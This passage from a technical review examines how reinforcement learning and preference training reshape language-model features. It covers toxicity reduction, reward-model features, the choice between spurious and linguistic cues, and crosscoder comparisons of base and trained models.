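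Reward training left these vectors nearly unchanged, and they still promoted the same words. Almost all of the model's weights kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with their original values, a rotation of about one degree or less. In runs where only two or four layers could change, the similarity was slightly lower but mostly still above 0.9995. Anand and Getzen describe the result as a wrapper around the old model. Training therefore had not erased the old negative features, but this doesn't explain how the model produced its positive reviews, since many tiny weight changes can also build a new feature.

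The activations changed more visibly. Anand and Getzen followed a single swear word through the network with a technique called the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into next-token predictions as if that layer were the last. The trained model predicted the word less strongly, and the difference appeared throughout the network. The changes in EleutherAI's model were therefore probably concentrated in the last two layers because of the freezing. If training had just turned down the negative units, as a simple account of reuse would predict, all ten of the most negative ones should have become less active, but some became more active. Anand and Getzen suggest that chance in the selection of units may explain this.

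They also tried to remove the negative vectors by adding a reward term for moving ten of them away from their original values. They found no setting that changed the vectors enough without damaging the model's language, although they did not try many.

Anand and Getzen modelled their work on an earlier study of toxic language, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). That study trained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the trainer supplies pairs of continuations, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, with the base model as the reference. The model does not write its own texts during training, so DPO is not reinforcement learning in the sense used so far, but its formula comes from the same objective of raising reward under a KL penalty.

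On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The units that promote toxic words kept their vectors, as the negative units did in Anand and Getzen's model, but became less active on average. Lee and colleagues traced this drop in activity to earlier layers. Training had added a roughly constant shift, which they call an offset, to the activations, and the shifted activations triggered the toxic units less strongly.

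The offset came from many small contributions. Most units are nearly inactive on any given token, but GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive unit a slightly negative value instead of zero, so the unit still adds a small, reversed copy of its vector. Training moved thousands of these vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset. The negative values reversed these changes, which together pushed the activations away from toxicity. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty causes this spreading because it discourages any large change, but they did not train a model without the penalty to test this.

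In both studies, the researchers could still get the trained model to produce the kind of text that training had suppressed. For toxicity at least, this is consistent with training having left the old features in place and made them act less often. But the design of the toxicity experiment favoured that outcome. Lee and colleagues had used a linear classifier to find a direction for toxicity, and they used it again to steer GPT-2 when generating the toxic half of each training pair. The two halves therefore differed along a feature GPT-2 already had, which made it easy for training to use that feature.

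### Larger models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, and found that the toxic units explain only a small part of the improvement. For each model, they took the 256 units whose vectors aligned most closely with toxicity and, in the base model, set their activity to its average level in the trained model. If training worked mainly by quieting these units, this patch should have reproduced most of the improvement. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

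| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After preference training | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Base model with the 256 most toxic units patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Base model with all units that moved away from toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |
| Base model with 55% of units adjusted by 1% | 0.203 | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.241 |

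The rest of the effect was spread over all the feed-forward units. Between 52% and 58% of them moved away from the toxicity direction, while the others moved toward it, and the small imbalance added up to a large drop in toxicity. Patching every unit that had moved away lowered toxicity more than training did in two models and nearly as much in the other two. This result was partly guaranteed, because Yang and colleagues had selected the units that moved away from the toxicity direction.

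Their last experiment avoids this problem because it uses nothing from the trained model. They took the 55% of units that the toxicity classifier ranked highest and changed each unit's activity by 1%, up or down, whichever made the text less toxic. This reduced toxicity at least as much as preference training did in all four models, though it made them somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences. A slight, widespread shift along a direction that already exists in the base model can therefore produce the trained behaviour, although training may have produced it in a different way.

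The direction may represent little more than vocabulary. Yang and colleagues also built one without a classifier, using the embeddings of ten words (an embedding is the list of numbers with which a model first represents a token). They subtracted the average embedding of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome" from the average embedding of five swear words. Adjusting units according to this direction worked almost as well. Training may therefore have reused a surface preference for or against certain words. The prompts provoke extremely toxic text, so they give little chance to see whether this preference extends to politely worded abuse.

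### Does the trained model represent its reward?

If a policy has learned what earns reward, its activations might reflect the reward it received for particular words. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, using three models with 70 to 160 million weights that they trained with PPO to continue film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a lexicon in which human raters had scored each word from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A text's reward was the sum of its words' scores divided by five, with limits at −10 and +10. This sum ignores how words combine, so "good" counts as favourable even in "not good".

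Marks and colleagues took sentences from film reviews and made three versions of each, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They recorded the activations in the layers that training had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to break them into sparse features. They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate the reward that the model associates with "great". For "awful", they used the negative of its distance from "okay". They then trained a probe, a simple linear model, to predict these estimates from the sparse features, and compared its predictions with the scores in the lexicon.

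The agreement was weak. The rank correlation was highest for Pythia-160m, at 0.093, which means the probe put two randomly chosen words in the right order about 55% of the time. The correlations for the other two models were 0.042 and 0.023, and neither was statistically significant. Marks and colleagues suggest that scores for individual words are too fine-grained for such a probe to recover, or that the models never learned them precisely. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, correctly classifying 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative words. These figures are hard to reconcile with the correlations, because a probe that sorts words this well should reach a rank correlation of roughly 0.35 on an even mix of positive and negative words, even if it orders the words within each group at random.

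The probes were at least 99.8% accurate on a coarser task, distinguishing text that the training would favour from text it would disfavour. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train four models, including the larger Gemma-2b, to be either more helpful or more toxic, then had another language model write favoured and disfavoured versions of each text.

The study did not compare any of these probes with one trained on the base model, a comparison needed to detect reuse. Its only baseline was a regression with random weights. Since Tigges and colleagues had found sentiment directions in Pythia models without any reward training, a probe on the original Pythia might separate "great" from "awful" just as well. The probes' accuracy therefore shows that the trained models contain information relevant to the reward, but the models may have had all of it before the reward training.

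Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the sparse features and pick out those related to the reward, then removed those features while the models wrote reviews. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. These features therefore accounted for at most a modest part of the models' reward.

The other result compares a model, Pythia-70m, before and after training with rewards from a sentiment classifier. GPT-4 linked 21 of 50 sampled features to opinions about films in the trained model, against 13 of 50 in the base model. Two random samples from the same set of features would differ by this much about one time in ten. Marks and colleagues also warn that GPT-4 may describe a general feature for negative opinions as specific to films, because they collected the activations on film reviews.

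### Features of the reward model

In several of these experiments, the reward came from another language model, whose features help determine what the policy learns. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) examined a reward model built from GPT-J, a language model with about 7 billion weights. To turn a language model into a reward model, developers replace the final step, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model on pairs of chatbot answers so that the answer people preferred gets the higher number.

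Riggs used sparse autoencoders with 32,000 features for each of six layers. He used a fast approximation to estimate each feature's effect on the reward, then removed the 300 strongest candidates one at a time to measure their actual effects. Many influential features were superficial. Features for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the reward, while a feature for "No problem!" after "Thank you" raised it, even when the exchange had nothing to do with the question. Removing such features usually closed only part of the gap in reward between two answers, so other features must also have contributed.

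The reward model's penalty for web addresses has a clear source in its training data. A reader of the post counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected answer contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred answer did, so always rejecting the answer with the link would be correct in 83% of those pairs. The reward model may have learned this rule from the preference data, but GPT-J's pretraining data surely included many web addresses, so GPT-J could already have had a feature for them.

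Riggs writes that most of a reward model's features come from pretraining and that preference training uses them, but calls this an "unsubstantiated hypothesis". The experiments can't confirm it because they don't compare the reward model's features with those of the original GPT-J. They also cover only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, so they could have missed features that matter for other pairs.

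Later evidence from the behaviour of reward models supports the hypothesis. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and others on Meta's Llama. Each model scored single-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to words about love and friendship. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest.

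The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions with no training beyond pretraining. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on different base models, using identical data and settings. The difference persisted across two sources of preference data and as the amount of data grew. This is evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining, though the study measured only scores and word probabilities and did not identify the features behind them.

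Christian and colleagues also compared models by reversing the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Given two models, the reversed formula gives the reward that would turn one into the other, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. They applied it to the step from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, giving extra weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. For the question about the greatest thing ever, the highest-scoring answer was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love".

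## If a surface cue and a linguistic cue both earn the reward, which does the model use?

When negative words and negative opinions occur together in film reviews, a policy that tracks the words earns the same reward as one that tracks the opinion. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) argues that in such cases the training data and the policy's inductive biases determine which behaviour the reward reinforces. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on one rule when several fit the data. To measure it, researchers train a model on examples where two cues always agree, then test it on examples where the cues conflict.

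### Sentences that fit two rules

Warstadt and colleagues used this ambiguous-training design to compare surface and linguistic features in RoBERTa. They trained the model on labelled sentences rather than with a reward. In one task, the label is 1 if the main verb is in the "-ing" form and 0 otherwise. In the training sentences, "the" also comes before "a" whenever the label is 1, and after it whenever the label is 0. The sentences below follow this pattern.

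| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | "The" before "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, label 1 | The boy who chased a dog was falling. | yes | yes |
| Training, label 0 | A boy who was chasing the dog fell. | no | no |
| Test | A boy who chased the dog was falling. | yes | no |
| Test | The boy who was chasing a dog fell. | no | yes |

A model that has learned the main-verb rule gives "A boy who chased the dog was falling" the label 1, while a model that has learned the word-order rule gives it 0. Warstadt and colleagues summarise many such decisions in a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's labels and those of the linguistic rule:

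LBS = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of test sentences that the model correctly labels 1 and 0 under the linguistic rule. FP and FN are the numbers it incorrectly labels 1 and 0 under that rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither. If a model follows the main verb in 90 of 100 test sentences of each kind, its score is 0.8.

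The 20 tasks pair four linguistic features with five surface features. Besides the form of the main verb, the linguistic features are an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, and the construction in "Sue is eager to sleep", which looks the same as "Sue is likely to sleep" but has a different structure. The surface features are sentence length, title case, "the" as the first word, "the" anywhere in the sentence, and "the" before "a". Warstadt and colleagues ran the tasks on 13 versions of RoBERTa. They pretrained twelve, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the standard version, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so memorising templates would not help.

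When both cues predicted the label in every training sentence, only the standard RoBERTa followed the linguistic rules with any regularity, and it still used the surface rule much of the time. The other models mostly used the surface rule. The researchers then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones in which the cues conflict and the label follows the linguistic rule. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences (10 to 30) were replaced. Models pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched.

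Even the models with little pretraining represented most of the linguistic features, so a lack of these features does not explain the results. The exceptions were adjectives and the "eager to sleep" construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. Models therefore represented most linguistic features long before they tended to use them. When either cue can earn the reward, finding the linguistic feature in the base model is not enough to predict that the trained model will use it.

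The choice also depended on the surface cue. Most models followed the linguistic rule rather than sentence length, even without conflicting examples, but they relied heavily on title case. The standard RoBERTa usually ignored whether "the" was present, even though that cue predicted the training labels perfectly.

More pretraining does not reliably lead to the linguistic rule. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from a 2023 competition for models pretrained on small amounts of text, and from some larger models for comparison. On six of the tasks, the standard RoBERTa averaged −0.37 and Llama 2, a far larger model, averaged −0.24. On the task that paired the main verb with word order, Llama 2 scored −0.96, so it almost always followed word order. ELC-BERT, a competition entry with a modified architecture and at most 100 million words of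 pretraining, scored 0.97 on the same task. The six tasks leave out sentence length, the surface cue that models tended to ignore, which may partly explain the low averages. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that the organisers dropped the test from later rounds, so there are no such scores from the competition for newer models.

### Extractability and evidence

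*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to predict which cue a model will use. The paper uses "target feature" for the cue that always determines the label and "spurious feature" for a cue that tends to occur with the target. The prediction depends on how easily the model can detect each feature and on how often the spurious feature appears without the target in the training data.

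They measure ease of detection, or extractability, by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine that two people have the same sentences and the same pretrained model, but only one of them knows which sentences contain the feature. That person wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. The first block of labels costs one bit each. Both people then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and its predictions make the next block cheaper. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability p, that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. They retrain the classifier after each block and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

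MDL = n₁ − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ)

where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block and the sum runs over all later labels. If the classifier learns the feature from a few examples, the total is small and the feature is highly extractable. Two features can therefore differ in extractability even if a classifier eventually detects both perfectly. Lovering and colleagues compare features by the ratio MDL(spurious)/MDL(target), which is above 1 when the target is easier to detect.

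This measure is an imperfect test of reuse because Lovering and colleagues let the whole model change while it learned to detect a feature, instead of reading the feature from fixed activations. A low MDL therefore means that the model can learn to detect the feature quickly, but in doing so it may have learned something that its original activations didn't contain.

The evidence is the share of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target feature. Lovering and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50% in 20 grammar tasks. For example, the target feature might be subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has only the spurious one, so the correct label is "ungrammatical". For each task, the researchers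 looked for the smallest share that brought a model close to perfect performance.

The easier the target was to detect relative to the spurious feature, the less evidence the models needed to use it. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the evidence required was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models often used it even though the training data favored neither feature. BERT and T5 could learn every target feature alone, so their errors came from the competition between features. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can keep a model from using a harder one during fine-tuning. They note that they have not shown extractability to be the cause, and suggest testing whether models use a feature more after extra training makes it easier to extract.

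The policy gradient gives one reason to expect this pattern, because a feature four times as active as another contributes sixteen times as much to the change in the score. Suppose the stronger feature is the spurious one, both weights start at zero, and each activation changes sign when its feature is absent. When the cues conflict, the target feature subtracts 1 from the spurious feature's 16. The score is then 15/17, or 88%, as large as when the cues agree, and its sign follows the spurious feature. Training has strengthened both features, but the model's behaviour on conflicting examples reveals only the stronger one.

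*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to explain why the amount of training data matters too. A learner that compresses its data has to describe its rule once, plus every exception to that rule. Suppose the spurious rule takes 100 bits to describe and the target rule takes 400. If 1% of the examples are exceptions to the spurious rule, marking them takes about 0.08 bits per example, so the target rule gives the shorter total description after about 3,700 examples. With 5% exceptions, it does so after about 1,050. With no exceptions, the spurious rule always gives the shorter description, however much data there is. This theory concerns supervised learning, and a policy trained by reward is not guaranteed to find the shortest description.

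### The same test with a reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They started from the smallest GPT-2, already tuned on film reviews, and trained it with PPO and a KL penalty. Each prompt was the opening of a review, usually with a short prefix in front, and the policy wrote 48 more tokens. The target feature in the prompt determined whether a positive or a negative continuation earned the reward:

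R(x, y) = M(x + y) if the target feature is present
R(x, y) = −M(x + y) if it is absent

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, and M a classifier's score for how positive the whole text is. R runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. To earn a high reward, the policy has to detect the cue and then write text with the right sentiment.

In the film-or-movie task, the target feature is the word "film" instead of "movie", and the spurious feature is an "A" at the start. The two features give four sets of prompts:

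| Prefix | Target ("film") | Spurious ("A") | Rewarded sentiment | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A film review:" | yes | yes | positive | yes |
| "Movie review:" | no | no | negative | yes |
| "A movie review:" | no | yes | negative | in varying amounts |
| "Film review:" | yes | no | positive | never |

If training uses only prompts with both features or neither, a policy can earn the full reward by responding to either "film" or "A". Testing it on prompts with only one feature then shows which it uses. A policy that responds to "A" writes praise after "A movie review:" and criticism after "Film review:", and gets a low reward on both.

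Cruz and colleagues built six such tasks and measured the extractability of both features in GPT-2 before reward training. When training included no evidence against the spurious feature, the average reward on the two conflicting sets rose with the relative extractability of the target feature. They then added prompts with only the spurious feature and recorded how many the policy needed before it earned a high reward on such prompts.

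| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(spurious)/MDL(target) | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace count | even number of spaces near the start | hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| Score | high rating out of ten | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Film or movie | "film" | "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign second | dollar sign | hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign first | dollar sign | hash sign | 1.58 | none |
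| Hyphen at start | hyphen at the start | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The trend also appeared in a larger GPT-2 and in four tasks that rewarded toxic or non-toxic text. For the larger model, the researchers had to use the smaller model's MDL values. In a simpler experiment, they trained a network with 15 million weights to write rising or falling sequences of digits, depending on a feature of the prompt. The spurious feature was always the digit 2. When the target feature was the digit 1, which was equally easy to detect, the network earned more than 90% of the possible reward with 10% evidence. It did not earn that much with the same evidence when the target feature was a match between the first and last digits, which had a relative extractability of 0.29.

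These results support reuse indirectly. A measurement on GPT-2 before the reward training predicted which cue the trained policy would follow, as one would expect if the reward acts mainly on what the model can already detect. But Cruz and colleagues did not examine the trained policy's activations, so the policy could still use new features to get from the cue to the output.

### How far the GPT-2 result goes

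The 50% figure for the whitespace task probably does not mean that GPT-2 learned to count spaces. At that level, half the training prompts have only the spurious feature, a quarter have both features, and a quarter have neither. A policy that always writes negative text is right for 75% of them and earns a high reward on every prompt with only the spurious feature. Cruz and colleagues found that reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features, where the policy should have written positive text. They suggest that the policy had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. If so, it did not learn to use the harder feature at any level of evidence they tried.

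Their selection of runs may have contributed to this. They discarded runs in which the policy did not earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, because they took that to mean training had failed. Those prompts reward negative text, so the rule keeps a policy that always writes negative reviews but discards one that always writes positive reviews. Removing failed runs is common practice, as the researchers point out, but this rule removes only some kinds of failure.

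On prompts with only the target feature, more evidence against the spurious feature helped in the score task, but in most other tasks it did not lead the policy to the right behaviour. One explanation is that the policy learned to require both cues. In the film-or-movie task, the rule "write praise after 'A film review' and criticism after everything else" earns the full reward in training, including on "A movie review:". It fails only on "Film review:", which training never used. So a high reward on spurious-only prompts shows that the policy no longer follows the spurious feature by itself, but it may not have learned to follow the target by itself.

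The six tasks also overlap. The whitespace and hyphen tasks, at the two ends of the range, use the same pair of features with the roles swapped, and the two dollar-sign tasks differ only in the order of the symbols. Nearly all the features are surface patterns. The rating is the closest to a linguistic feature because it depends on what a number means, but the policy could have memorised which numbers count as high. The experiment therefore tests whether the model uses the easier of two cues, and we can apply its result to linguistic cues only if we also know how extractable they are in the base model. The results from RoBERTa and Llama 2 suggest that a model would often use word order rather than the form of the main verb.

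### Larger models and cues with a meaning

Models sometimes favour the linguistic feature. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, applied the ambiguous design to GPT-3 without changing its weights. The prompt contained 16 labelled examples. In one version, all the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. GPT-3 then labelled new reviews by sentiment and largely ignored whether they were about films or restaurants. It also favoured sentiment over length, final punctuation, capital letters and the presence of single words. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions still favoured sentiment over punctuation when the prompt included examples whose labels contradicted sentiment.

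On tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-following version used the intended feature. Averaged over all tasks except sentiment, the original model's answers agreed with the intended feature in 39.5% of the cases where the cues conflicted, compared with 59.1% for the instruction-following model. No preference would give 50%. So models use some linguistic features much more readily than others, and training after pretraining may change which cue a model uses.

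In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and the reward depended only on the final answer. In some runs, every factual question carried a tag that named a web index as its source, so both the tag and the question's content indicated that searching would help. The researchers then put the tag on maths problems to make the two cues conflict.

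On simple maths problems, the tag raised the rate of searching from 0.9% to 40.1%, and on harder ones from 2.7% to 22.6%. Before the reward training, the tag had almost no effect. The policy still did not search on most tagged problems, so it was not relying on the tag alone and ignoring the content of the question. The extra searches lowered accuracy only slightly (from 84.4% to 83.0% on the simple problems), so a reward for correct answers would barely reduce them.

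The meaning of the tag mattered. When Yang and colleagues marked the factual questions with a line like those in programming files, searching increased by at most 3.5 percentage points. A model should detect either kind of tag easily because both are fixed strings, so ease of detection alone does not explain the difference. Pretraining may have left a connection between web sources and searching that the reward then strengthened. Such a connection would be hard to see before reinforcement learning, when the model searched on less than 0.5% of the maths problems, because even doubling a probability of 0.2% adds only 0.2 percentage points.

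A tag had little effect when the policy was not learning the task that the tag accompanied. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed near its starting level on the hard maths problems, where tags produced no comparable increase in Python use. Yang and colleagues conclude that a shortcut forms only once the policy has learned to use the tool reliably, though they compared just two tools. They also varied how consistently one cue, an instruction about answer format, accompanied the search questions. On the harder maths problems, this cue increased searching by 11.7 points when the match was 80% but had no effect when the match was 70%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

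*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between meaningful and meaningless cues. The researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, for matching human ratings of image quality. Each prompt also contained one of two versions of a text cue. For about 90% of the training images, one version appeared with high-quality images and the other with low-quality ones. In control runs, the researchers shuffled the cues so that they no longer predicted quality. They then gave each trained model the same image with each version of the cue and measured how much its rating changed on a 1-to-5 scale.

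| Text cue | Change in rating before training | After training with a predictive cue | After training with a shuffled cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Source described as good or bad | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Suggested rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 0.01 |
| Neutral sentence repeated eight times or given once | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.01 |

The base model already responded to the two cues with a relevant meaning. Reward training amplified this response when the cue predicted the reward and nearly removed it when the cue did not. This fits reuse well, because training changed the strength of an existing response. When the meaningful cues were reversed at test, the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from about 0.88 to roughly zero. The meaningless cues had weaker effects, but the repeated sentence still shifted ratings by more than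 half a point, even though the base model had hardly responded to it. The base model probably represented such an obvious repetition, in which case training gave an existing feature a new use. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not look for the cues in the model's activations.

Using the text cue may have been reasonable in this experiment. The model judges image quality imperfectly, so a cue that is right for 90% of the images adds useful information during training. In the film-or-movie task, the word "film" completely determines the reward, so the "A" adds no further information.

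### Cues in the text the model writes

In all these experiments with reward training, the competing cues were in the prompt. A reward for sentiment or rhyme depends on the output instead, which is a different problem and harder to study conclusively. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant cues in the answers used to train Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. For instance, the preferred answers to questions about a document might contain a date that had nothing to do with the question. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and a related preference method, and put the cue in either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

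Models trained by supervised fine-tuning did better than those trained by preference methods on questions about documents, with an accuracy of about 40% to 48% compared with 30% to 34%, but worse on maths. Raising the share of examples with the cue sometimes reduced accuracy, sometimes had little effect and occasionally increased it. Shuieh and colleagues measured whether the answers were correct but did not count how often the models inserted the irrelevant date or word, so a model could have learned the cue and still been scored as correct.

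Unlike these methods, reinforcement learning trains a policy on text it generates itself, so its outputs determine what evidence it learns from. Suppose a reward for negative film reviews depends on the opinion expressed, and the base model sometimes writes "not bad at all". That phrase contains a negative word but not a negative opinion, so it gets a low reward, which is evidence against relying on single words. If the base model almost never writes such phrases, training does little to teach the policy to distinguish the word from the opinion. If it writes them often, training makes them rarer, so the evidence shrinks as the policy learns. An experimenter can set the share of conflicting prompts directly, at 1% or 5% for example, but can influence the share of conflicting outputs only indirectly, such as by choosing prompts that make them more likely. A test with rhyme and spelling would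 face the same difficulty.

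## Does reinforcement learning add features that the base model lacked?

Experiments with competing cues show which cue a policy follows, but not whether it does so through an old feature or a new one. Telling the two apart requires a single list of features for the base model and the trained model. A crosscoder provides this by learning one dictionary for both, whereas separately trained sparse autoencoders learn separate dictionaries whose entries need not correspond. Studies with crosscoders have found few new features after reinforcement learning, but a crosscoder can mislabel old features as new and overlook new ones.

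### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, and for each token the crosscoder receives two lists of activations, one from each model. Its encoder combines them into a single set of feature scores:

f = ReLU(E_B a_B + E_T a_T + b)

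Here a_B and a_T are the activations of the base model and the trained model, E_B and E_T are learned matrices, b is a learned list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Each feature therefore has one score per token, which applies to both models. Each model has its own decoder, which turns the scores back into an approximation of that model's activations:

â_B = D_B f + c_B
â_T = D_T f + c_T

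A feature corresponds to one vector in D_B and another in D_T, so it can have a different direction and strength in each model. The c terms are learned constants. Training the crosscoder means minimising

‖a_B − â_B‖² + ‖a_T − â_T‖² + β Σ f_k (‖d_B,k‖ + ‖d_T,k‖)

where d_B,k and d_T,k are the two vectors for feature k. The squared terms measure how badly the approximations fit. The last term is a penalty that pushes the crosscoder to explain each token with few features. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the trained model, its base vector adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so it shrinks to zero. The relative decoder norm makes use of this:

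relative norm = ‖d_T‖ / (‖d_B‖ + ‖d_T‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, 1 means only the trained model has it, and 0 means only the base model has it.

If a policy is rewarded for negative film reviews, a feature for contempt might have a vector of length 0.3 in the base model and 1.2 in the policy. When the feature has a score of 2 on the word "dreadful", it adds a vector of length 0.6 to the base model's reconstructed activations and one of length 2.4 to the policy's. Its relative norm, which is the policy's length divided by the sum of the two lengths, is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. This is reuse, because the reward has strengthened a feature that the base model already had. If the base vector had length zero, the relative norm would be 1 and the feature would look new. The ratio ignores direction, so two vectors of equal length give 0.5 even if they point in different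 directions.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a dictionary of 1 million features and found 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative alignment. The researchers suspect that in those cases Claude 3 Sonnet uses a concept from the base model in a new way. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues likewise found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features tend to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings.

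### Two ways of training on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained each of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, both ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no KL penalty and rewarded correct final answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they had the models imitate complete solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those that reached the right answer. A reward for correct answers is broader than one for sentiment or rhyme, so the results apply to narrow rewards only by analogy.

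Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 26% to 77%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68%. On SciQ, a science test, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 78.5% to 89.5%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 51.8%. Qwen2.5-7B improved less outside maths. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 0.6 to 4.4 points on four tests and lowered its score by 1.5 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

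Shi and colleagues trained a separate crosscoder for each pair of base and trained models, using activations from the middle layer. Most features had relative norms near 0.5 after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, however, a substantial number scored above 0.8, and some came close to 1. Others were close to 0, which suggests that the model had largely stopped using them. After reinforcement learning, very few features came near either end. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast.

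They confirmed this with one crosscoder covering the base model and both trained versions. For each feature, they divided the length of each model's vector by the sum of all three lengths, so a fully shared feature scores one third for every model. Supervised fine-tuning again produced many features that belonged mainly to one model, and reinforcement learning produced far fewer.

Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints during each training run, trained a crosscoder on each, and listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms. Under supervised fine-tuning, many features that appeared on the list early stayed on it. Under reinforcement learning, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning forms features slowly and keeps reordering them.

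The evidence for this turnover is weak. Shi and colleagues note that features from separately trained crosscoders are not directly comparable. The large overlap under supervised fine-tuning suggests that strongly model-specific features could still be matched. But when few features are model-specific, a list of 50 must include many that are nearly shared, and small random differences could determine which ones appear. Du and colleagues avoided the matching problem by using one frozen dictionary for all checkpoints. They also linked the changes to formatting tokens, which Shi and colleagues did not do.

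### When an old feature looks new

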